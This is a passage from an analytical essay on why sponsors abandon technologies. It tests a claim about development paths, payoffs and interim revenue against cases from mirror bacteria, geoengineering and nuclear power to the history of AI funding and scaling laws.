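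Forgoing mirror bacteria meant giving up little. Their main practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) similarly finds few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition.

Scientists responded quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, by two of the 38, reports that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the analysis and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment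 (2025).

Institutions varied more in what they did:

- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but as of February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of one.
- Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder, announced in November 2025 that it would not pay for research towards mirror organisms. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse.
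- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* lists large foundations and drug companies such as the Wellcome Trust and Pfizer, and found that no major funder of this kind had yet adopted a specific policy.
- The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.
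- In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, seven years after its own science foundation had paid for work towards them. The ban is in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which says that stopping privately funded work of this kind would take further legislation.

Mirror bacteria therefore pass the first three parts of the test. There was a willing sponsor, the technology seemed feasible in time, and those who stopped gave harm as their reason. Nobody can yet tell whether work would resume if the harm went away. *Confronting risks of mirror life* says that its signatories would change their minds if there were compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and researchers could gather some of that evidence safely. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of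 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, wants laboratories to check whether the immune system would fail to detect mirror bacteria, which they could do without building any. If the results were reassuring and funders came back, that would be good evidence that fear had stopped the work.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, does not share the fear. He expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones and survive poorly. But the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded in June 2026 that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. Their view carries some weight because they do not object to every dangerous experiment. Wain-Hobson complains in *More tedium to call out* that they have been "fierce supporters" of experiments that alter the abilities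 of viruses and other infectious agents.

A warning alone had not stopped work on mirror cells. Scientists wrote in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but funders were still paying for the work in 2019. By 2024 there was also a detailed technical report, and its contributors included some of the people best placed to build mirror cells.

The restraint could become harder to maintain if drug makers want mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins easier to manufacture. It would also solve one of the hard problems in making a mirror bacterium, so work on a profitable product would bring a dangerous organism closer. Sunscreen and molecular assemblers had no such problem in common. According to WHO, some scientists think nobody should make a mirror ribosome. Fady would rather nobody made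 one, but could accept it if its makers never put it into a cell.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, which suggests an enormous temptation to use it.

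The gain would be much smaller for any one actor. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, which is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the benefit to the world. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for a similar amount or less. An oil company would gain only marginally and might lose customers. The global estimate is also optimistic, since it assumes that geoengineering would avoid most of the cost of climate change. Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, reports that more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and could have dangerous side effects.

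Opponents of solar geoengineering have mostly stopped research rather than deployment. Until 2006, even publishing on the subject was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers appeared a year. Outdoor experiments remained rare. AI Impacts reported in 2023 that scientists had tried twice since 2010 to test injecting particles into the stratosphere, and that neither experiment had taken place.

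Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, as did environmental groups. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, the flight never happened, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

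SCoPEx had willing donors, and nobody doubted that a balloon could carry two kilograms of dust. Its opponents did cite harm, though they worried less about the dust than that the research would make deployment more likely and weaken efforts to cut emissions. So the experiment passes the same three parts of the test, but the decision to stop was not made by the people who wanted to run it. It belongs in Maas's category of restraint that outsiders impose.

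Full deployment is a weaker case of restraint, because no government has offered to pay for it. AI Impacts thinks large countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to show that the risks are small. If so, opposition to small experiments has helped prevent researchers from gathering the evidence a willing sponsor would need. This supports Maas's point about motives, since a technology may be unproven because people were afraid of it.

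Private companies have since tested how far the restraint extends. Make Sunsets, an American start-up founded in 2022, launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but after the company launched balloons in Mexico, the government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, said in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million to develop reflective particles and a way to disperse them. It says it would deploy the particles only for governments.

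Scientific disapproval restrained development well when researchers depended on universities, public funders and advisory committees. Companies backed by investors need none of these, so that restraint has weakened. Restraint on large-scale deployment hasn't been tested in the same way. Stardust's $60 million is at most 6% of the direct cost of one year's deployment, on AI Impacts' figures. The company also still needs a government as its customer, and a government that wanted to buy would be a harder test of restraint.

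### Giving up biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. The programme had begun in 1943. By 1969 the Army had a stockpile of finished weapons, and trials in the Pacific had shown that aircraft could spread living agents over large areas. A long development path cannot explain the decision, because the United States had already completed it.

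Nixon said he ended the US biological weapons programme because the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. But officials also doubted their military value, since biological agents take days to work, depend on the weather, and can infect the attacker's own side. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him asking privately what use germs were as a deterrent when the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

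There was also a strategic reason. Biological weapons could be much cheaper than nuclear ones, so an American programme risked showing poorer countries how to threaten the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson made this argument to the administration. The concern is about harm, but mostly to the country making the decision, so it would not meet AI Impacts' definition.

There is still a good case for calling the decision restraint, because the technology worked, the government had been paying for it, and the president cited its dangers at the time. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its own programme, which AI Impacts considers the best example of a government secretly doing what others regard as unethical. When the Soviet programme became public in the early 1990s, the United States did not restart its own. It may have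 held back on principle, or because a nuclear power had little to gain from the weapons.

### The price of holding back

Maas's claim holds up best against the objection if it means that the three features reduce how much a worried sponsor has to give up by abandoning a technology. The features don't give anyone a reason to fear the technology in the first place.

Suppose the invented programme from the discussion of investment, which costs 1 a year and pays 40 if it works, has an 80% chance of success. A sponsor that stops at the start gives up the present value of its expected gain from going ahead.

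| Development path | Interim revenue | Price of stopping at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | None | 16.1 |
| 15 years | One and a half times the cost | 11.5 |
| 15 years | Half the cost | 3.9 |
| 15 years | None | 0.05 |

A sponsor who counts the possible harm to other people as a loss of 1 in every case would give up only the programme in the last row and go ahead with the other three.

If the chance of success on the 15-year path without revenue falls from 80% to 75%, the programme is worth −0.4, and a sponsor will drop it whether or not that sponsor cares about anyone else. This is the case the objection describes, where the programme is a poor investment. The features therefore make restraint easier only while the technology is still worth something to its sponsor. Once its value is negative, the sponsor would drop it with or without sincere fears, so an outsider can't tell from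 the decision whether the sponsor had any.

Other things can also make a programme easier to give up, as nuclear weapons did for biological weapons and chemical synthesis has done for mirror bacteria. These cases are evidence that people will stop for fear of harm when they lose little by stopping, but they are much weaker evidence of what people would do if they had to give up a great deal.

Some of those trying to prevent mirror life want to make sure that people give up little by not building it. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report by the research organisation RAND, includes measures to reduce the incentives for building it. Adamala and colleagues want anyone who tries to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, which would deliberately keep the development path long. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*,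 John Glass, one of the 38, describes how the situation might change if a future drug company promised that its mirror life was completely safe and asked the public to trust it.

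## Which technologies do not fit the pattern?

If the three features fully explained abandonment, sponsors would drop long, unprofitable programmes and keep technologies that already make money. The table sorts some cases by whether they had the features and whether people kept or abandoned the technology.

| | Pursued | Given up or held back |
|---|---|---|
| Features mostly present | The American atomic bomb, the Moon landings, fusion research | Nuclear aircraft, Pluto, Orion, breeder reactors in most countries |
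| Features mostly absent | Computer chips | Nuclear power in Italy and Germany, human challenge trials for vaccines |

Nuclear aircraft and computer chips fit Maas's claim, but the atomic bomb and German nuclear power do not. Maas hedged his claim, so a few exceptions can't refute it, but they help show what else affects whether a technology is abandoned.

### The atomic bomb

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The project earned no revenue during development, and when the Army took over in 1942, nobody knew whether a bomb would work or be ready before the war ended. But the path turned out to be short, and the Army tested a bomb only three years later, in July 1945.

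The government paid heavily to shorten development. Managers built plants for several methods of producing bomb material at the same time, before anyone knew which would succeed. Paying for speed can make financial sense. In the invented example, 15 years of work at 1 unit a year needs a 79% chance of success to break even. Doing the same work in five years at 3 units a year lowers this to 46%, because the sponsor waits less time for the payoff. Even if the faster schedule raised the cost to 5 units a year, the break-even chance would be 76%.

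If losing to a rival would also cost the sponsor 40, as in the earlier example of an enemy's weapon, the chance of success the crash programme needs at 3 a year falls further, to 23%.

War doesn't always lead to this decision. In 1942 the German Army concluded that an atomic bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and handed the research back to civilian scientists. German officials faced the same physics and the same war as the Americans but expected a longer development path. This partly supports Maas, because the prospect of a long path discouraged a sponsor with an urgent need.

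Some physicists tried to hold nuclear technology back before there was a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Katja Grace examines the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to persuade colleagues to keep their work on fission secret, and finds that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Szilárd was one of the strongest advocates of restraint, but fear that Germany might build a bomb led him to help write the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned of this possibility and helped start the American programme.

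### Apollo

President Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May 1961 to pay for landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, eight weeks after asking it to end the nuclear aircraft programme. Apollo cost about $25 billion, took eight years to reach the Moon and produced nothing to sell. A long development path, an uncertain payoff and a lack of interim revenue therefore can't explain why he backed Apollo and not the nuclear aircraft.

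Between the two requests, the Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was not that interested in space, and that spending on it made sense only as a way to beat the Soviets. Hatz cites a study of the space race that also emphasises prestige as a motive for countries to compete in technology.

NASA's flights before the Moon landing also brought prestige, because they put astronauts on television and gave Congress something to show for its money. Apollo therefore had an interim payoff, although it had no interim revenue. Sponsors of secret programmes like the Manhattan Project can't benefit in this way. Once Americans had landed first, later landings added much less prestige, and in 1970 NASA cancelled three that it had planned.

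### Fusion research

Governments have paid for fusion research since the 1950s without getting a power station. If a sponsor discounts future money at 10% a year, a 50-year programme that costs 1 unit a year must pay 1,164 units at the end to break even, even if success is certain. At 3%, the programme must pay only 113. A patient sponsor can therefore justify a programme that a company would reject. The possible payoff is also enormous, since fusion could supply electricity for centuries without carbon emissions.

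Private investors are less patient, but they have also invested in fusion. By the industry's own count, private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025, none of it from selling fusion power. A large investment in one of them that August took the total past $10 billion.

One reason for the investment in fusion is that the path to a reactor may have become shorter. In December 2022 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory produced a fusion reaction that released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, and magnets have also improved. Another reason is that early investors don't have to wait for a reactor. If a company reaches a technical milestone and its shares rise, they can sell to somebody more optimistic. Rising share prices can partly replace interim revenue as long as new investors keep arriving.

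One could also count fusion either as a single technology that people have kept pursuing or as dozens of projects that they abandoned. The field has lasted seventy years, but its sponsors have dropped many individual machines, including the mirror facility at Livermore.

### Nuclear power

Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, although a station that is already running has none of Maas's three features: its development is finished, its owner knows what it can do, and it earns money. AI Impacts cites an American estimate that electricity from an existing station costs about $29 per megawatt-hour, less than half the cost of power from the cheapest new coal plant.

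In its case study of nuclear power, AI Impacts reports that closing about half of Germany's nuclear stations added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, caused climate damage worth $1.8 billion a year and led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was worth $0.2 billion a year. If these estimates are even roughly right, Germany did not close the stations because they were a poor investment.

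Italy gave up nuclear power much earlier. After the Chernobyl disaster, 70% to 80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, and by 1990 Italy had shut all four of its nuclear stations. A later government, which wanted to build new ones, estimated that the decision had cost more than €50 billion. AI Impacts converts that to €1.8 billion a year, but spread over the 21 years from the referendum to that government's election, it is closer to €2.4 billion. Either way, it came to roughly €30 to €40 a year for each Italian, which few voters would have noticed. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected the plan for new stations.

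The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts could not tell whether opponents had intended this or whether regulators had little reason to want new plants.

The value the United States gave up is harder to estimate. AI Impacts assumes that American builders could match South Korea's construction costs, which are a quarter of American costs. Nuclear electricity might then be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and moving a fifth of the country's supply from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths. But moving the same amount from gas would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. American utilities have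 since replaced much of their coal with gas, so the direct savings available now are probably much smaller.

Cheap alternatives also make the recent history harder to interpret. *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that solar power and batteries have improved so much since the 1980s and 1990s that nuclear power can now have only a niche role, although its writer wishes the country had built many more reactors in those decades. A utility that declines to build a reactor today may just be choosing something cheaper. Germany's closures are better evidence of restraint because its stations already existed.

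AI Impacts considers accidents important in these decisions. Germany's government decided on its final nuclear phase-out within months of the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, although the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation there. But the accident helped an anti-nuclear movement that already existed. Nobody had started building a new German reactor since 1982, and an earlier coalition had adopted a slow phase-out. Chancellor Merkel's government had reversed that phase-out, then changed its mind after Fukushima.

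France got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2021, even though the French knew about the same accidents. The government announced its nuclear plan after the 1973 oil crisis without public or parliamentary debate, and protesters had much less success than in Germany. The technology was broadly the same in both countries, so its development path can't explain why they made opposite choices.

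As with breeder reactors, neither Italy nor Germany had to fear what a neighbour might do with the technology it gave up. This made acting alone much safer than it would have been with a new weapon.

### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then infect them with the disease instead of waiting for them to catch it. This needs fewer volunteers and takes about two months, whereas the conventional final trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines took four. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in COVID-19 challenge trials, but researchers ran only one, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

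AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. It spreads the pandemic's total US losses, in dollars and lives, evenly over 25 months and calculates that two fewer months would have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. Comparing deaths before and after the vaccines arrived gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives saved. AI Impacts thinks both methods probably underestimate the savings.

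The two-month estimate optimistically assumes that researchers would have finished their preparations by July 2020, when the conventional trials began. They would have had to grow the virus to medical standards, find a dose that made people only mildly ill and arrange secure hospital units. According to AI Impacts, this usually takes 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. Even on the eight-month schedule, researchers would have had to start in November 2019, before doctors had identified the disease.

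AI Impacts also describes a riskier plan, in which volunteers would have caught the virus directly from patients. This might have saved six months, but AI Impacts calls that figure very speculative because manufacturers might not have been able to produce the vaccine any sooner. Another study, cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimates that the trials would have saved one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. Both ends of that range work out to 720,000 years of life per month saved, so most of the uncertainty is about the number of months.

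The vaccine makers had a nearly finished product and governments waiting to buy it. AI Impacts estimates that one of them could have earned billions of dollars in extra profit by finishing two months early. But in its summary of the case studies, AI Impacts is less sure that the companies could have captured the value, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly.

In any case, the companies could not make the decision alone. In the United States an institutional review board, a committee that judges the ethics of medical research, must approve a trial. Congress created the boards in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. A board may become notorious for approving a harmful trial but gets little credit for approving a successful one, and researchers can't appeal if it refuses.

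This shows a limit of Maas's list. In the invented example, only the sponsor loses profit if a profitable programme is abandoned. A review board loses almost nothing by rejecting it, however much the company or the public loses. Interim revenue is therefore a weaker obstacle to restraint when someone with no share in it can stop the work.

Such people also need others to obey them. AI Impacts thinks a company that infected volunteers without permission would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. It expects strong norms against breaking the rules to deter companies even when the rules are mistaken.

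### How blocking use slows development

AI Impacts also found that stopping people from using a technology can slow its development. As builders of early nuclear stations gained experience, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs directly. They also reduced the number of new stations and small design experiments, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make reactors cheaper and safer.

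If each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%, an industry that misses three doublings loses enough learning that it pays almost twice as much as it otherwise would. High costs then discourage further orders. AI Impacts sees a similar feedback loop in solar geoengineering, but is less sure that the rarity of challenge trials has made researchers worse at running them.

This makes Maas's features harder to interpret, because restraint can produce them. The American nuclear stations that Pindyck studied had all three features by 1982, but regulation had caused much of the delay and uncertainty. Someone who recorded the features only then might mistake these effects of regulation for the reasons nuclear power was easy to abandon. Testing Maas's claim therefore requires recording the features before opposition begins.

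### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counts most nuclear weapons programmes as abandoned, but his total includes states that only considered a programme. This makes the count weaker evidence that states can hold back than it first appears. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons.

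About two-thirds of the countries that explored the idea therefore never got a weapon, but ten of the 17 that launched a programme (59%) did, despite a long development path and no revenue from the weapon itself. (Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launches, which would make it 63%.) South Africa later dismantled its weapons, but even if its programme counts as abandoned, fewer than half of the launched programmes were abandoned.

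The totals also depend on how sources define possession. An American Academy of Arts & Sciences article counts Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine among the countries that eliminated nuclear arsenals, because they inherited Soviet weapons. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* leaves all three out of its list of countries that possessed nuclear weapons, because they never had operational control of the ones they inherited.

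According to the Academy's article, most countries that started civil nuclear programmes also seriously considered military ones, and the overwhelming majority of those gave up long before they had a weapon. A reactor can supply electricity and also make plutonium, so it gives a state something useful on the way to a bomb. On Maas's account, this should make the weapon harder to give up, but Sweden's history suggests that it can also make giving up easier.

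### Sweden's bomb

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. Its defence research agency worked on the weapon, and from 1947 a mostly state-owned company, AB Atomenergi, developed civil nuclear energy. The two worked together, according to Jonter's *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*. The company chose reactors that used heavy water and Sweden's own unenriched uranium. If the fuel was changed often, such reactors could produce plutonium for weapons as well as energy.

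*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001), which draws on the agency's declassified files, concludes that Sweden had the latent capacity to make nuclear weapons by 1955, two years earlier than other scholars had thought. The agency planned for 100 tactical weapons to use against an invading army.

Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first favoured the bomb, but his party was divided, and in 1956 he persuaded its leaders to postpone the decision. The delay gave opponents time to campaign and let supporters continue the technical preparations. In 1958 parliament approved research only on protection against nuclear attack. Jonter found that the agency exceeded this limit at least a couple of times, although Anders Fröman, who had worked there, disagreed with his account of the protection research.

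Sweden lost little by waiting and could still change its mind, because its civil programme was building much of what a weapon would need. Quantitative research suggests that this may be common. According to an abstract posted by the Rising Powers Initiative, the capacity to make nuclear weapons raises the chance that a state will pursue and acquire them, but also the chance that it will reverse course, because restarting later would be easier.

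Then the most economical reactors for making electricity no longer helped much with making a bomb. In the late 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, which light-water reactors use, on condition that buyers did not put it into weapons. Weapons material is harder to get from the spent fuel of these reactors than from that of heavy-water reactors. Jonter (2019) explains in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* that Sweden found its heavy-water programme too expensive once this cheaper option was available. It built a heavy-water reactor at Marviken but never put it into operation.

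Other things changed as well:

- In 1957, 40% of Swedes supported nuclear weapons and 36% opposed them. By 1965 only 17% supported them and 69% were opposed.
- The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the money for nuclear weapons. The air force worried about losing its new fighter aircraft.
- Swedish commanders came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden, although there is no evidence that Washington ever told them so.
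- Erlander himself had decided by 1961 that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable.

Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and formally ended its nuclear weapons programme. It still lacked a plant to extract plutonium, a supply of heavy water and a finished way to deliver a bomb. Jonter (2010) estimates in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that Sweden was within a few years of being able to make a bomb.

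The civil programme had kept a Swedish bomb feasible for two decades, much as Maas's claim implies. But it also meant Sweden could give up the bomb and keep its nuclear industry. How an interim product affects restraint therefore depends partly on whether the sponsor can stop at that product and still get what it wants.

### Why a list of abandoned technologies is not enough

Suppose a researcher finds 80 abandoned technologies, 60 with Maas's features and 20 without. The list is weaker evidence for his claim than it looks, because it doesn't include how many technologies of each kind people started. It is therefore compatible with any of these invented histories.

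| Begun with the features | Begun without them | Abandoned with the features | Abandoned without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 20% |
| 300 | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 600 | 100 | 10% | 20% |

In the top row, the features triple the rate of abandonment. In the middle row, they make no difference, and 60 of the 80 cases have them only because most technologies do. In the bottom row, technologies with the features are half as likely to be abandoned as those without. A longer list wouldn't help, because the same three explanations would still be possible if the researcher found 120 cases with the features and 40 without.

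We lack information about technologies that survived. Neither Maas's survey nor AI Impacts' collection was meant to include all the programmes that carried on. Bleek's count does include the programmes that succeeded, so it can give a rate. But nearly all nuclear weapons programmes had a long development path and no revenue from the weapon, so there is no comparison group without those features.

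A better test would start with every project that one kind of sponsor began in a given period, such as every large reactor project that the American government funded between 1950 and 1980. The researcher would decide in advance what counts as a separate project, record each one's features at the start and then find out which survived. Governments pay for most of the long programmes with nothing to sell, so if the sample also included companies, a difference in survival might only mean that elections end programmes more often than shareholders do.

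## Did AI research once have these features?

For most of its history, AI research had a long development path, an uncertain payoff and little to sell along the way. Governments funded much of it and sometimes lost patience, which led to downturns that researchers call "AI winters". Sponsors in Britain, Japan and the United States gave up on ambitious AI goals between 1973 and 1993, but none did so out of fear of the technology.

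### The Lighthill report, 1973

In the early 1970s the main British centres for AI research, at Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted money for expensive American computers. The Science Research Council had helped set up the Edinburgh department with a sizeable grant. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that the council was now worried that AI research was not delivering what it had promised. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion, and he spent 39 days on the work.

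The council published Lighthill's survey, with replies from researchers, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He found some respectable work on automating particular tasks and on computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of attempts to build general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the other two kinds of work. He doubted that AI was a coherent field without that connection.

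Lighthill thought many researchers had overlooked what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten options at every step must check 100 sequences to look two steps ahead and 10 billion to look ten ahead. A computer ten times as fast lets it look only one step further. Programs did better when their authors gave them a lot of human knowledge about one narrow problem, such as working out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. But that knowledge was of little use for other problems, so a successful program did not bring general AI much closer.

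He was also pessimistic about the commercial prospects. Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little useful result, and he doubted that it would soon be versatile enough to be worth selling. Reading handwriting seemed to him "completely out of reach". Meanwhile, conventional engineering had produced an automatic system that landed large aircraft better than human pilots. AI therefore faced an alternative that already worked, as the nuclear aircraft did once there were ballistic missiles.

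Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and that the next attempt at a major programme did not come until 1982. Lighthill may not be solely responsible for this. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered him early on, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

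The downturn was also less widespread than its reputation suggests. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the field grew steadily through the 1970s. He points out that membership in the AI group of the main American computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. One British sponsor had cut its funding, but researchers elsewhere continued their work.

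Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that machines could be more intelligent than people by 2000. He treated this as another inflated promise and a reason to be sceptical of the field, and did not discuss whether such machines would be dangerous.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project in 1982 to develop a new kind of computer. The project's archive, *Aim of the Project*, describes a plan to combine parallel processing, in which many processors share the work, with logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. A prototype was due by the end of the project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

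The engineers built parallel machines that could run logic programs, but companies found little use for them. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster and cheaper, and could run almost any software. Japanese executives still saw a benefit in the training the project had given hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, according to a June 1992 *New York Times* article excerpted by Watkins.

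The Japanese government funded the Fifth Generation project for its full ten-year plan and another year of evaluation, and started a different computing programme. This is a weak example of abandonment, since the government kept its original commitment and then declined to extend it. It declined because the results were disappointing, and fear of intelligent machines had no visible part in the decision.

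### The Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 to 1993

The Japanese project helped to start a larger American one. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), formerly ARPA, Orion's first sponsor, published *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan to create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The fullest history of the programme, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), reports that many in Congress were more alarmed by Japan's computers than by the Soviet Union. DARPA eventually spent just over $1 billion on the programme.

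The programme had something very like an "assembly roadmap". Its planners drew a pyramid with chip manufacturing near the bottom, then new computer designs, then AI software, and military applications near the top. All the parts had to work together. The finished machines were supposed to run ten billion instructions a second and to see, hear, speak and think like a person. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* explains that DARPA tried to win over the armed services by promising a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy.

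Some parts of the initiative succeeded. By 1989 one speech system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. Lighthill had thought a system could learn to recognise words from many different speakers only if its vocabulary was about as small as the ten digits. The Navy got useful planning software. Another planning program handled logistics in the 1991 Gulf War, and its admirers claimed it justified all the money the initiative had spent on AI.

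But DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Computer vision could not turn millions of data points into a reliable picture of a scene. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, worked when engineers built them for one task, but nobody could produce a general version as a base for all the others. Some of these systems became commercial products, but as with the narrow programs Lighthill described, selling them did little to solve the general problem.

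Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 made matters worse, and then Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought the agency should back whatever was advancing fastest, and he cut funding for AI. His successor, Barry Boehm, was also sceptical about AI, but leading researchers convinced him that the field might not survive without DARPA's money, and he restored the funding. So AI in the United States at that time came close to having another of Maas's features, a single institution that "owns" the technology.

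In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists the initiative as a case of abandonment and says that DARPA "axed" it and moved the money to more applied uses, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Roland and Shiman describe a more gradual end. By the late 1980s it was clear that the programme would not produce machine intelligence, and DARPA turned to building very fast computers for scientific problems while still spending money under the old name. "Only the accountants noticed" when the initiative ended on 30 June 1993.

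Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility worried in the 1980s about autonomous weapons and about links to President Reagan's missile defence plan. But Roland and Shiman write that the group had moved on to other concerns by the time the programme faded, and they do not credit it with any part in the outcome. DARPA gave up machine intelligence because it could not get the parts to work together.

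The initiative therefore supports Maas's claim that such features make stopping easier, but it isn't an example of restraint. Later events help confirm this, since sponsors returned when the work became cheaper and more promising, without waiting for anyone to show that it was safe.

### How AI lost the features

The eventual solution depended on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Researchers had worked on them since the 1950s, and interest revived in the 1980s. The revival influenced Strategic Computing for a while, but neural networks went out of fashion before the programme ended. Five later developments shortened the path, reduced the uncertainty or brought in money.

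The earliest was the graphics chip, which the computer games market paid for. To draw a moving scene, a graphics chip does similar calculations for many points at once. Training a neural network also involves many multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) explains that competition for the large games market drove down the price of graphics chips, which could speed up training by a factor of 50 or more.

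In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to identify what was in a photograph. Each program could make five guesses. Theirs missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. They had trained it for about six days on two gaming graphics cards, so a sponsor no longer needed a billion-dollar programme to find out whether this approach to vision worked.

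Large internet companies could then make money from AI research. They already had search engines and advertising systems with vast numbers of users, so even a small improvement in ranking results or predicting clicks was valuable. Google also began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. The next year, its researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that almost all leading chatbots now use, and tested it mainly on translation. Translation was therefore an interim product on the path to more general AI. To improve it, Google had to solve the next problem on that path, whereas making better sunscreen did not require solving the next problem in building molecular assemblers.

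### What scaling laws made predictable

A company could still not be sure that a much larger network would be much better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how performance changed with size, training data and computing power. Their measure was the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When the model was the right size for the computing power and had enough text, they found approximately that

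loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

This is a power law, so multiplying the computing power by a given number multiplies the loss by the same fraction whatever the starting point. Here, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%.

| Computing power | Loss, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 |
| 100 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 |

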